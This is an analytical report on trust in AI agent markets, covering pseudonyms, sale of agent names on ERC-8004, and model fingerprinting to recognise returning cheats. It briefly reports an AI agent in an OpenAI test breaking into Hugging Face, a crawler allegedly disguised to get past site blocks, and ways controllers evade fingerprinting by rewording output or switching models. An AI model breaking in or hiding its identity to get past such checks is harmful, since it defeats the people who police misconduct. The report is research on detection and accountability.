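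South Korea once required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post, and to keep the verification data even after a post had disappeared. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. It accepted the aim of reducing defamation and abuse, but held that less intrusive means were available, such as deleting posts or tracing the people who wrote them afterwards.

A seller who takes strangers' money has a weaker claim to anonymity than someone who criticises the government, but a market doesn't always need the seller's real name. Moore (2018), in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity, and Deliberation*, separates three things that debates about anonymity often confuse. *Durability* is how hard it is to change names, *connectedness* is whether what someone does in one setting can be linked to what they do in others, and *traceability* is whether an observer can find the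 real person. A seller's record needs durability. Traceability is useful when a customer goes to court, but other customers don't need to be able to trace the seller themselves.

With a *verified pseudonym*, an issuer checks who Alice is and gives her a credential for one stable name, but doesn't tell the market her real one. Under that name she delegates authority to each of her agents, including AgentX, with a budget and an expiry date. The market can tell that a real person is behind AgentX and that she is the same person as last month. If AgentX cheats, the market can lower her standing, which she can't sell or transfer to a new account. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep her real identity and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

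Verified pseudonyms work less well if a seller has a different one in each market and nobody can connect them. The seller could then cheat in one market and start afresh in another, as they could with two trusted names in the same market. An issuer could prevent this by telling the second market that the newcomer has an unresolved complaint, without revealing who they are or where the complaint came from. But unfair complaints would also follow honest sellers, who would need a way to appeal. The more durable a name is, the more harm a mistaken ban does, because its owner can't start again under a new one.

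### Front men and shell companies

A controller with a bad reputation may pay someone else to pose as the agent's owner, or set up a company with no assets. Every signature would be valid, but complaints would go on the record of a stand-in who never meant to trade and loses little from them. Closing a firm and opening a successor can have much the same effect.

In the running example, a borrowed identity has to cost more than about 44 to deter cheating. Suppose the front man's only risk is that a court makes him repay the 50 the customer lost. If courts succeed nine times out of ten, he expects to lose 45 and will charge at least that, which is just enough to deter the controller. If they succeed half the time, he may accept 25. If he owns only 20, he can't lose more than that, however good the courts are, and neither can a shell company with 20 in the bank.

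The ABCD paper acknowledges that its signatures can show who is liable but can't make that person pay, except from money the system has already locked up. A market that can't tell a real owner from a front can require a deposit or limit how much advance payment a new owner's agents may accept. Someone with a long record of honest trade would also charge more to act as a front, because they would lose that trade too.

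### Who checks the issuers

Binding also requires customers to trust whoever checks identities. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, now TrustArc, which claimed to have verified the privacy policies of the websites it certified but often made no checks. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because the worst websites had the most to gain from it. An issuer that is paid by the controllers it checks also has a reason to be lenient.

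If every market relied on the same issuer, that issuer could put someone out of business everywhere. Having several issuers reduces this power but lets a cheat choose the least careful one. If ten issuers each allow one name per person but don't compare their lists, one person can get ten names. In the running example, a seller could cheat under nine of them, one after another, and then trade honestly under the tenth, for a total of about 345 instead of 100. To prevent this, the issuers would have to recognise one another's applicants, which brings back something close to a central register.

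The ABCD framework lets each agent create its own identifier instead of relying on an issuer, so one controller can create any number of them. The paper says that its theorem on Sybil resistance covers only attempts to impersonate a registered agent. The framework relies on blockchain fees to prevent mass registration, and the paper says these should make registering large numbers of agents prohibitively expensive. However, Xiong and colleagues found mass registrations on the ERC-8004 registries, which suggests that such fees don't make them prohibitively expensive.

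### Agents that nobody answers for

Some agents will have no identifiable controller. The owner may have abandoned the agent or used a pseudonym from the start, and anyone with a computer powerful enough to run an openly available model can set up an agent without asking permission. Binding can't hold such an owner accountable, but it can influence how others treat the agent.

Chan and colleagues suggest web browsers as a model, because they warn users about websites without a secure connection. An agent could likewise receive a warning about other agents that lack certain safeguards, and a missing owner could be one reason for the warning. Customers could then refuse to deal with the flagged agent, or pay it only after delivery.

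The lower earnings of agents without a verified owner resemble the dues that newcomers pay, except that they last until someone accepts responsibility for the agent. They are hard on honest owners who have good reasons to stay anonymous, but give other honest owners a reason to identify themselves. If an agent without a verified owner earns 5 a round in the running example and one with a verified owner earns 10, verification is worth 50 to an honest controller. A controller who plans to steal doesn't care about those later earnings, so customers still have to limit how much an agent without a verified owner can take before it delivers.

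## Company names and brands behind AI agents

Even a verified owner has little reason to protect her record if she is about to stop trading. In the running example, a seller in her last round earns 10 by honest work or 50 by cheating, and she has no later sales to lose. A firm's name can outlast the people who run it, so if they can sell the name when they leave, they have a reason to stay honest until then.

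### The reward for a clean retirement

With six rounds of dues, a new name is worth 53 and an established one 100, so a successor would pay up to 47 for the retiring seller's name. The seller receives the money a round later, so it is worth 42 to her today. She therefore earns 52 in total if she stays honest, including the sale, and 50 if she cheats, because nobody would buy her disgraced name.

The successor may plan to trade for only one round himself. He pays 47, earns 10 honestly and sells the name for 47. In a 1990 essay on corporate culture, the economist David Kreps described how a series of short-lived owners can maintain a firm's good name this way. Culture matters because no contract covers every situation. Outsiders need a simple principle for judging whether the firm treated them fairly, and the name keeps its price only while its owners follow that principle.

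The price depends on how customers treat newcomers. If customers trusted every new name immediately, nobody would pay for an old one. With five rounds of dues instead of six, the name would sell for only 41, and the retiring seller would do better by cheating.

Tadelis (2002), in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, found that a market for business names makes incentives "ageless". In his model, sellers work for two periods and customers pay in advance. Some sellers always do their best, while opportunists work hard only if it pays. A success lets a young opportunist charge more in the next period. An old one has no next period but can sell the successful name, and buyers will pay exactly the extra amount it lets them charge. Young and old opportunists therefore gain the same from a success and work equally hard.

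### Why customers must not see the sale

A good record is evidence about the person who earned it. If customers knew that a name had just been sold, they might treat the new owner as a beginner, and he would then have no reason to pay for the name. In the working-paper version of his article, Tadelis warns that the market for names can collapse if changes of ownership become public.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, showed that some names will be sold if customers can't see the sales. If no names were sold, every good name would belong to whoever had earned it, and customers would pay its holder more. A newcomer could then gain by buying a name from a retiring seller, who has no more use for it, so some names would be sold after all.

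A name may keep some of its price even when sales are public. The sale makes the record less useful for screening owners, but the threat of losing it can still deter cheating. In the running example, a buyer who has paid 47 for a name makes 53 by trading honestly and 51 by cheating and starting again. Customers who understood this could keep dealing with him even though he had earned none of the praise in its record.

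### Who buys a good name

Tadelis concludes in both papers that honest sellers can't reliably outbid the others for good names. If only good sellers bought good names, customers would trust anyone who held one and pay accordingly. He argues that an opportunist would then value such a name more than a good seller would, because a good seller can expect to earn a good record by her own work and so has better prospects without the name.

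*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2000) studies competent and inept firms that compete for the name of a firm that has closed. Competent firms tend to buy average reputations and build them up, while inept firms do better by buying a very good reputation and running it down, or by buying a poor one.

For example, suppose a competent firm satisfies 80% of its customers and an inept one 40%. If customers think a firm is as likely to be competent as inept, one success raises their estimate that it is competent from 50% to 67%. If they are already 95% sure, a success raises it only to 97%, so a competent firm that buys such a trusted name can barely improve its reputation. If an inept firm buys the name, customers are still 86% sure it is competent after one failure and 68% sure after two, so it can charge good prices for a while before they catch on.

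Theft is a more serious risk than incompetence when the buyer of an established name can copy an agent. Suppose a thief wants to rob customers once and then disappear. Without an established name, he would have to wait out six rounds of dues, which would reduce the value of his theft by 47%. With one agent he can steal 50, so he would pay at most 23 for a name, and an honest buyer offering 47 would outbid him. With three copies he can steal 150, so he would pay up to 70 and outbid the honest buyer.

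The retiring seller has no reason to turn the buyer down. She behaved well to the end and gets more for the name than she expected, while customers who trusted her record bear the loss.

### What sales cost honest sellers

Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, found that being able to sell their names can leave good sellers slightly worse off. In their model, each seller works for two periods and has a fixed chance of success, anywhere from 0 to 100%. A successful service is worth 1 to the customer and a failed one is worth nothing. Sellers who fail can take a new name for free.

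| | Names can't be sold | Names can be sold secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Customers pay a seller with a new name | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Customers pay a seller with a successful name | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Premium for a successful name | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Price of a successful name | – | 0.11 |

Sales of names halve the premium because only half of the successful names then belong to people who have just succeeded, whereas all of them would without sales. Another third belong to newcomers, and one in six belongs to someone who has just failed, dropped their old name and bought a better one. Customers can't tell these groups apart, so they pay all of them the same, an effect Marvel and Ye call dilution.

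Good sellers get the missing 0.11 back when they sell their names, and they lose little by waiting. For a seller who succeeds 80% of the time and values income in the next period at 0.9 times income now, the loss is less than 1% of her career earnings.

Even a small loss can affect who enters the market. If entry is expensive, too few good sellers join, and banning sales of names helps because it lets them earn the premium sooner. If entry is fairly cheap, too many poor sellers join, and allowing sales helps by deterring the weakest. In the same example, everyone enters under either rule when entry costs less than about 0.84. Registering an AI agent costs a few cents at most, so this model gives no reason to expect that a ban on selling names would change how many agents register. Building a capable agent can cost far more, so the rule might matter there.

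Sellers in this model can't cheat or decide to work harder, so Marvel and Ye leave out the main benefit that Tadelis found. They acknowledge this and say a legal rule has to balance the two. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with a finite number of generations and imperfectly informed buyers, and concluded that trade in names didn't improve what buyers received and could make it worse.

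The halving of the premium also depends on the equilibrium that Marvel and Ye chose, in which a name with one success sells for as much as a name with ten. They give reasons for choosing it but don't claim it is the only possible outcome.

### One brand over thousands of agents

A company seldom sells its name, but it may put that name on thousands of agents. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents that each earn 10 a round from honest trade, and its future trade is worth 90,000. One agent can make 40 more by stealing than by working honestly. The theft doesn't pay if it drives away more than one in 2,250 of the firm's customers. A firm with a single agent would be deterred only if it stood to lose about 44% of its future trade.

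Customers can therefore be forgiving and still keep a large firm honest. If one honestly done job failed by accident each round, and each failure drove away one customer in 2,250, the firm's value would fall by only about 0.4%. If all customers left at the first mistake, a firm with that many agents would fail within a week.

The shared brand also covers different versions. A customer who leaves because of last year's model punishes the firm even if this year's model is much better. Judging the new model by the old one is a poor way to predict its conduct, but the risk of losing customers gives the firm a reason to test each version before release.

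All of this assumes that the firm decides what its agents do, but in practice its managers decide. *Ownership, governance, and the brand-capital firm* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2017) models a company whose only asset is its reputation and whose managers don't own it. To protect that reputation, the company needs an oversight system that could work, and it has to base managers' later pay on the prices its products fetched earlier. Its owners must also be outsiders who know little about the oversight system. A manager who gets a bonus this year for cutting the cost of running an agent has less reason to worry about next year's complaints.

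#### Many companies using one model

The calculation changes when independent companies run agents on the same model and customers blame the model for a theft. Suppose each of 1,000 companies runs one agent. If a theft drives away one in 2,250 of the model's customers, the company that stole gains 40 and loses about 0.04 in future trade. The developer also loses, but it didn't choose to steal and may not know which company did.

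The developer can act more like a franchisor, which lets others use its name and expels those who damage it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests that developers of the underlying models could act as gatekeepers by demanding valid credentials from each agent, checking it against a list of sanctioned agents and putting a separate watermark in its output. The few companies that can afford to train such models are publicly known, so they are easier to hold to account than the operators of millions of agents. Developers can no longer act as gatekeepers for a model once they publish its weights.

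The paper also describes shared punishment. The agent that did the harm would face the heaviest penalty, its supervisors a lighter one, and the organisation would lose reputation. Other agents in the organisation could go on probation if they were responsible for monitoring the offender. These penalties encourage colleagues to report misconduct early, but can also encourage them to hide it together.

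#### White-label agents

A *white-label* product is made by one company and sold by another under its own name. If a shop's white-label support agent invents a refund policy, customers blame the shop. The model's developer loses nothing unless the shop complains or changes supplier.

This can work well if the shop is a large and careful buyer. It sees thousands of conversations, so it can judge the model better than any single customer could, and the developer has to worry about losing the whole contract. The arrangement works badly if changing supplier is expensive, or if the fault is too rare for one shop to notice.

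#### Firms with little to lose

Small firms have fewer customers to lose by cheating, and firms in trouble have less future business to lose. If a firm has an even chance of going out of business after each round, it gives the next round a weight of 0.45. Honest trade is then worth 18 to it, far less than the 50 it can get by cheating. The prospect of selling its name does little to keep a firm honest if it owes money, because creditors will take most of the price.

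An owner can also close a company, leave its debts behind and open another, known as a phoenix company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares this to a sanctioned agent that clones itself and gets new credentials. Larger firms sometimes change their names to leave a bad reputation behind without closing. Marvel and Ye mention ValuJet, an American airline that became AirTran after a catastrophic crash in 1996, and WorldCom, which became MCI after its accounting scandals. They write that few new customers will know of such changes.

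#### Incidents outside the product

Agents that no customer hired can damage a company's brand. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test for which OpenAI had reduced the agent's refusals, so it is weak evidence of how the company's ordinary products behave. If customers left because of it, OpenAI would still have a reason to contain its tests better.

OpenAI's total revenue wouldn't show whether customers reacted this way, because in a fast-growing market sales can rise after an incident and still be lower than they would have been without it. A better test would compare contract renewals at OpenAI with renewals at a rival that had no such incident at the time. It would also separate customers who run agents with access to important systems from those who only use a chatbot, since the first group has more reason to care.

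### Agent names as tokens

The ERC-8004 registries make an agent's name easy to sell. Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, whoever owns an agent's token owns the agent, and ordinary applications for trading such tokens can handle a transfer. According to Quicknode (2026), which provides blockchain services to developers, the designers chose a transferable token mainly so that an agent's history would follow it through "any sale or team handoff".

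A transfer leaves the feedback in place, but Xiong and colleagues note that the registry deletes the address to which customers should send payments, so money doesn't keep going to the old owner.

The new owner can also edit the agent's description file, so he can buy a well-rated name and point it at a completely different program. American trademark law is meant to prevent this kind of sale. Under that law, as Marvel and Ye explain, an owner can sell a mark only along with the business that makes the product. The international TRIPs agreement on intellectual property, which the United States has signed, lets owners sell a mark with or without the business.

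Selling an agent's token together with its weights, instructions and memory would be closer to selling a business. The old record would still be good evidence of the agent's abilities, though the new controller could change its instructions the next day. The registry doesn't distinguish this kind of sale from the sale of a name alone.

In Tadelis's model, sellers trade names in secret, but a blockchain records every transfer of a token. A customer can look up when the token last changed hands and ignore all earlier feedback. If every customer did this, a good name would have no resale value, and a controller about to retire could not profit from selling it. But the sale is effectively secret from customers who read only the average score.

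A seller can also avoid leaving a trace by handing over the secret key to the account that holds the token, or by selling the company that owns the account. In both cases the blockchain still shows the same owner.

Transfers are common, but many aren't sales. Besides Nookplot, Xiong and colleagues describe a platform called Execution Market that registered 194 agents and sent 125 of the tokens to 40 other addresses. These platforms seem to register names for users and then deliver them. A count of transfers would therefore greatly overstate the trade in reputations. A better measure would include only tokens that had feedback before they moved, and would check whether the recipient paid the sender.

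### Names that can't be sold

Some developers want to tie an agent's identity to its owner with a *soulbound* token, which the holder can't transfer. RNWY, a company that offers such tokens, warns that an operator could otherwise build up a trusted agent and sell its ERC-8004 token. Other agents would still see a trustworthy record, and the buyer could defraud them before bad feedback arrived. With a soulbound token, the buyer would have to obtain the seller's secret keys or start a new record.

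RNWY assumes that operators won't sell an agent's keys because the same keys control their other assets. But an operator who plans to sell can easily keep each agent in a separate account from the beginning. A soulbound token therefore stops open sales more reliably than hidden ones, which are more dangerous because customers can't see them. The token would work better if it were tied to a verified person or company, who can't hand over an identity as easily as a key.

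RNWY would let an agent have two kinds of token, a transferable one to show who controls it and a non-transferable, or "soulbound", one to show who it is. The company compares this to the sale of a firm, where the buyer gets the firm's reputation but not the former chief executive's. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* mentions soulbound identifiers as one way to give software "identity friction", the difficulty people have in changing their bodies and social ties to escape punishment.

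*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal posted on an Ethereum research forum, uses a soulbound token to bring an agent's records together. The agent registers once, then links its ERC-8004 names on other blockchains by signing with the key recorded for its owner. Approved reporters submit its ratings from each blockchain, so the agent could show a new customer on one blockchain the ratings it earned on another. But the agent can choose not to link a name with a bad record, and customers have to trust the reporters.

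An honest controller whose key is lost or stolen can't move a non-transferable name to a new account. A scheme that allowed such moves would need some way to tell recovery from a sale.

A ban on selling records also means that a controller who plans to stop trading can no longer be rewarded for a clean record. In the running example, the retiring seller again chooses between 10 for trading honestly and 50 for cheating. Partial bans have much the same effect. If customers gave a bought record less weight and its price fell from 47 to below 44, she would cheat.

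A market could replace the sale of names with a deposit of 45, returned one round after a seller retires without cheating. A seller who stole in the last round would lose slightly more than she gained, by the same margin as a cheat who pays the entry fee of 45 to come back. Sellers would then stay honest in the last round, and no customer would have to deal with a stranger under a trusted name. But a seller would need the 45 before she started, whereas she could build a saleable name through good work.

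## Recognising an AI agent under a new name

A market that can't stop an agent with a bad record from registering again may still be able to recognise it. In the running example, shunning a quarter of returning cheats would cut honest newcomers' dues from six rounds to three. Software ought to be easier to recognise than people, because re-registering an agent changes only its name. A *fingerprint* is a pattern in a model's outputs or weights that identifies the model.

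Researchers developed most fingerprinting methods for other purposes, such as checking that a company serves the model it advertises or proving that someone copied a model.

| Question | What the tester needs | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which known model is this? | Answers to a few chosen questions | The closest model on a list |
| Do two services run the same model? | Hundreds of answers from each | No difference big enough to detect |
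| Does one model derive from another? | Usually the weights of both | Shared ancestry |
| Does the model carry its owner's mark? | A secret question, and a mark planted before release | The model came from the owner's copy |
| Did one agent hold both conversations? | Text of the conversations | The same model and similar instructions |

### Questions that give a model away

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) adapts a method security testers use to identify a remote computer's operating system by sending it odd messages. The researchers collected about 50 questions and searched for a small set that best distinguished 42 models. A useful question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different instructions.

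Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Few of the models tested knew their own names, some claimed to be a rival's product, and a controller can tell an agent to lie. But even a false answer can be distinctive of the model, and "Who created you?" was one of the most useful questions for telling models apart. Requests that models refuse also work well, because each model tends to refuse in its own words, whatever its instructions.

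LLMmap sends eight questions and converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. A small neural network, trained on answers from known models, combines the lists. One version of the network outputs a model's name. Another produces a signature, and the tester looks for the most similar signature in a database. The tester can add a new model to the database without retraining the network.

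The first version named the right model 95.3% of the time, under instructions it hadn't seen in training. The signature version was right 91% of the time, or 81% for models left out of its training. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with a version of Llama that another company had trained further.

A controller can make recognition harder by replacing any answer that looks revealing. When Pasquini and colleagues did this for two types of question, accuracy fell by more than half, but a tester who switched to other questions recovered most of it.

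Later work has focused more on the set-up around the model. *AdaptPrint* (2026) treats a fingerprint as the result of a model, its configuration and the question, and assumes that the model stays the same during the short test. An agent that sends different requests to different models breaks that assumption.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A market may want to compare two agents directly instead of finding each on a list. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the same questions to a trusted copy of a model and to a service that claims to run it. They then count the positions at which two answers to the same question have the same character. The test statistic is

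D = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 30 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 34, and an answer from the trusted copy agrees with one from the service at 25. D is then 30 + 34 − (2 × 25) = 14. If both sets of answers came from the same model, D would be close to zero.

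To judge whether 14 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same.

The test used ten answers to each of 25 questions. In the median case, it detected changes such as compressing or watermarking a model 77.4% of the time. It nearly always detected a completely different model, but missed about a quarter of swaps between closely related Llama models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1.

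*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) was less encouraging. On smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time and often only about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate. The same model could also look quite different at two reputable hosts because their software differed.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test, the rank-based uniformity test, which uses probabilities instead of matching characters. It takes one answer from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks them all by how likely the trusted copy was to produce each. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

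#### Hidden instructions and tool choices

Both tests can report a different model when only the instructions have changed. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added three different hidden instructions to each of five models without changing the weights. The test from Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test did so in 8. Adding a single blank space was enough to make the first test give the same wrong result for three of the five models.

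Wang and colleagues look at which tools an agent picks. They give it 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do equally well, such as different calendar tools for scheduling a meeting. The agent faces each task 50 times, with the tools in random order. Suppose a trusted copy picks three calendars 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the suspect picks them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. The squared differences for that task are 0.16, 0.16 and 0, a total of 0.32. The tester adds up these totals for all the tasks, weighting each task equally, and again uses shuffling to decide whether the result is too large to be chance.

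The method told the two models apart in all 630 possible pairs of 36 models, and it gave a false alarm in one of the 15 cases with hidden instructions. Fifteen cases are few, but the result makes sense because an agent can greet users differently and still prefer the same calendars.

#### Absence of a difference is not a match

These tests are designed to find evidence that two models differ, but identifying a returning cheat requires evidence that two agents are the same. A test may find no difference because it used too little data. When Wang and colleagues repeated each task only 5 times instead of 50, about a third of the pairs of different models passed as identical. A market operator who treated "no difference found" as a match would have made a false accusation in each of those cases.

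The published checks against evasion also test whether one model can imitate another, which is harder than what a returning cheat has to do. Wang and colleagues tried to make a cheap model imitate an expensive one. Telling the cheap model how the expensive one behaves didn't work, and training it to copy the expensive one's choices worked only on the tasks used in training. Mixing the two models worked, but the provider had to answer 40% or 50% of requests with the expensive one. A returning cheat's agent only has to stop resembling its old self. New instructions probably wouldn't hide the old model from a test based on tool choices, but switching to another company's model would.

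Switching models is already common among companies that resell access to them. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Wang and colleagues tested whether 24 such services provided the models they claimed to. They found that 45.8% failed, and one sold the small model GLM-4-9B as GPT-5. Some failures could be false alarms, since the audit relied on the models' text, but that wouldn't explain a swap as blatant as the GLM one.

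### Weights, activations and ancestry

A tester who has the files of two models can compare them directly, but two copies that behave identically can have different files. For example, an owner can reorder a model's internal units, along with their connections, without changing any answer. HuRef, a method from 2023, therefore compares combinations of weights that such reordering doesn't change. Its score is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional.

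REEF, from 2024, compares activations, the numbers inside a model while it reads. The tester gives both models the same texts and records, for every pair of texts, how similar the activations are. If K holds these similarities for one model and L for the other, after subtracting the averages, the score is

Σ KL / √(Σ K² × Σ L²),

where the sums cover every pair of texts. The score is high if texts that look alike to one model also look alike to the other. REEF needs to see inside both models, so it can't test an agent that only answers messages.

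These methods test for *lineage*, the chain of models from which a given model was made. A lineage test should still match a model to its original after further training, whereas an equality test should not. Using an equality test, Gao and colleagues could usually tell a model from its original after one short round of extra training on 1,000 examples.

Heavy training can also hide a model's lineage. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares Llama-2-7B with models that others made from it. The table gives similarity scores for some of them, with training sizes in word fragments, the units of text that models process.

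| Derived model | Extra training | Weights compared directly | Rearrangement-proof weights | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CodeLLaMA | 500 billion | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

A cheat who trains an open model on a few million words is therefore unlikely to hide the model's origin, and few cheats could afford to train on 500 billion. *SELF* (2025) recognises a model by its singular values and eigenvalues, which summarise a matrix of weights. It reports that a version of Llama-2-7B stayed recognisably close to the original even after training had badly damaged its performance.

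When a model's weights are secret, a tester has to infer its lineage from its behaviour. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) changes a question slightly and measures how the answer shifts, to estimate roughly how the model responds to its input. Its similarity scores stayed high when a second model reworded the questions before they reached the tested model, and when the researchers added noise to the tested model's output scores.

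Simpler clues, such as the number of word fragments that services often report for a message, can mislead. That number depends on how the model divides up text. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) concludes that matching counts show that two services process text in the same way, but not reliably that their models belong to the same family.

### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can make a model easier to recognise by planting a mark in it before release. Usually, the owner trains the model to give secret replies to secret questions. If a stranger's model gives one of those replies, it is probably derived from the owner's. Success is measured by the share of secret questions that still get the planted reply.

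Some marks last much better than others. When *KinGuard* (2026) trained marked models further on ordinary instructions, one earlier type of mark disappeared entirely and another became unreliable. Deleting 5% or 10% of the characters in the secret question also defeated a method that depends on exact wording. KinGuard's own mark, which plants a body of knowledge instead of a single reply, survived these deletions every time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks survived compression and, in most models, further training. Both papers test their own methods, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

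Marks mainly protect developers whose models others steal. They would help a market more if a developer gave each customer's agent a different mark, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests, because others could then tell apart two customers using the same model. But a customer could switch to another developer, or have another model reword the agent's text, which destroys the usual watermarks unless their designers have taken special precautions.

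### Linking two conversations

An agent can be recognised by the effects of its instructions as well as its model. Instructions shape how it greets people, how long its answers are and when it asks for payment. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) wanted to know whether two scam messages came from the same source. They trained a neural network on pairs of conversations, some with the same agent and some with agents that shared a model but had different instructions. Their program chatted with the agents about ordinary subjects to hide the test from anyone watching.

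The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random pair from the same agent than to a random pair from different agents. Guessing gives 0.5. For agents with instructions that were not in its training data, the network reached 0.77 from one conversation per agent and 0.94 from 50. On the chat assistants of five airlines, it reached 0.87 and 0.93 after the researchers removed the airlines' names, destinations and flight details.

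On conversations with suspected scammers, the AUC was 0.96 at first, but it fell to 0.81 without the messages that the scammers had repeated word for word. Repeated text makes scammers easier to catch, so a market should use it when it is available.

Rewording every reply with another model lowered the AUC by about 0.10 when the network had one conversation per agent, but with ten conversations per agent it returned to 0.94. The network seems to rely on what an agent does in a conversation as well as on its phrasing.

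#### How much writing style reveals

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how well a model can still be identified after someone disguises its text. For each answer, their classifier chose which of eight models, each from a different family, had written it, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Text available | Right answers |
|---|---|
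| Original answer | 81% |
| Reworded by another model | 72% |
| Reworded, then without formatting, capitals or punctuation | 56% |
| The same, but only 50 words | 22–27% |

Closely related models were harder to separate. Between pairs of Llama models, where guessing would be right half the time, the classifier was right 61% to 72% of the time. Modarres and colleagues also made a series of lightly adapted versions of one model. The classifier could tell strongly adapted versions from the original, but for the Llama model it could hardly tell each version from the next.

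The kind of work affected the classifier's accuracy as much as the disguise did. When the researchers trained it on other sets of questions, it was right about 95% of the time on arguments and advice but only 36% on rewriting tasks, which leave a model little freedom. Agents that fill in orders and invoices have even less freedom, so their text may reveal very little, and their choice of tools is probably a better clue.

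### Traces that the controller leaves

Some traces come from the controller or their computers, so they remain when the model changes. An agent may always wake at the same minute, pay from a wallet that received its first coins from the old agent's wallet, or connect from the same internet address. Xiong and colleagues used the source of a wallet's first funds to group reviewers on the ERC-8004 registries, and a market could use it to look for returning sellers.

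Unrelated agents can share such clues by accident. Their wallets may be funded through the same exchange, thousands of customers rent computers from the same few companies, and agents built with the same popular program may run on the same default schedule. A careful cheat can avoid leaving these clues by using a fresh wallet, a different host and a random delay.

A dispute from August 2025 shows how hard it can be to identify who is behind a pattern of web traffic. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of visiting sites that had barred its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Cloudflare said it set up new websites that no search engine listed, told all crawlers to stay away, and then asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The service answered with details of their contents.

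According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came instead from a program that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare said it had identified the program using machine learning and network signals, and that the program made three to six million requests a day. Cloudflare dropped Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

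Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. It also argued that a program fetching a page because a user has just asked about it isn't a crawler in the usual sense.

Cloudflare's test websites are stronger evidence than its figure of millions of requests, because they don't depend on a fingerprint. If Perplexity's service knew what was on a page that nobody else had reason to visit, some program had fetched it on Perplexity's behalf. The figure of millions relies on a fingerprint that a browser service's other customers could share, and outsiders can't verify the number without the details of Cloudflare's method.

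A market could set a similar trap for a returning agent. It could tell the old agent an invented fact, such as a discount code that exists nowhere else, and see whether the new agent ever uses it. If it did, that would show a link through memory or through the controller, even if the two agents ran different models. The trap only works if the market sets it before the old name disappears.

### One fingerprint, many controllers

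Even a test that always identifies an agent's model correctly can't identify its controller, because many controllers use the same model. Suppose 2,000 of a market's 10,000 agents run the model that a banned agent used. The test flags all 2,000, and misses the banned agent's controller if they have switched to another model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* makes the related point that nobody yet has a dependable way to tell apart thousands of agents with the same structure.

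Tests that detect differences in agents' instructions narrow the search, but different controllers can use the same instructions too. Tens of thousands of agents on the ERC-8004 registries share one description, and companies that buy the same white-label agent may run almost identical instructions. White and colleagues treat a shared model and shared instructions as a good proxy for a shared criminal organisation. That inference is reasonable for scam scripts, which criminals have little reason to publish, but much weaker for a shop assistant that anyone can set up from a template.

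A cheat can exploit this by copying an honest rival's public instructions and using the same model. When he then misbehaves, the rival will look like the same agent under a new name.

### Why most matches can be wrong

When offenders are rare, most of the agents flagged by a test can be honest, even if the test distinguishes controllers well. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 agents are returning offenders and a test has a 99% chance of being right about each agent. It flags all or nearly all of the 20, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,980 honest agents, which is about 100. About five in six of the roughly 120 flagged agents are therefore honest.

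The market has to compare each newcomer with every offender on its list, and each comparison adds a chance of a false match. White and colleagues' best published setting, with 50 conversations per agent, detects 76.1% of true matches and wrongly matches 7.3% of pairs of different agents. The table applies both sets of error rates to the same market, assuming that errors in different comparisons are independent, which real errors may not be.

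| Test | Offenders flagged, out of 20 | Honest agents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% right, one verdict per agent | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% right, compared with 20 old records | 20 | 1,820 | 1.1% |
| White and colleagues' rates, one comparison | 15 | 730 | 2.0% |
| White and colleagues' rates, 20 old records | 19 | 7,790 | 0.2% |

A test that catches all 20 offenders could wrongly flag only about one in 4,500 honest agents if nine in ten of its flags are to be right.

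A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another test that is right 99% of the time would clear all but one of the 100 honest agents, and about 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two writing-style tests would probably both flag an honest agent that shares the offender's model and instructions. It makes more sense to follow a style test with a different kind of evidence, such as the source of the wallet's funds.

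#### Using a match to set dues

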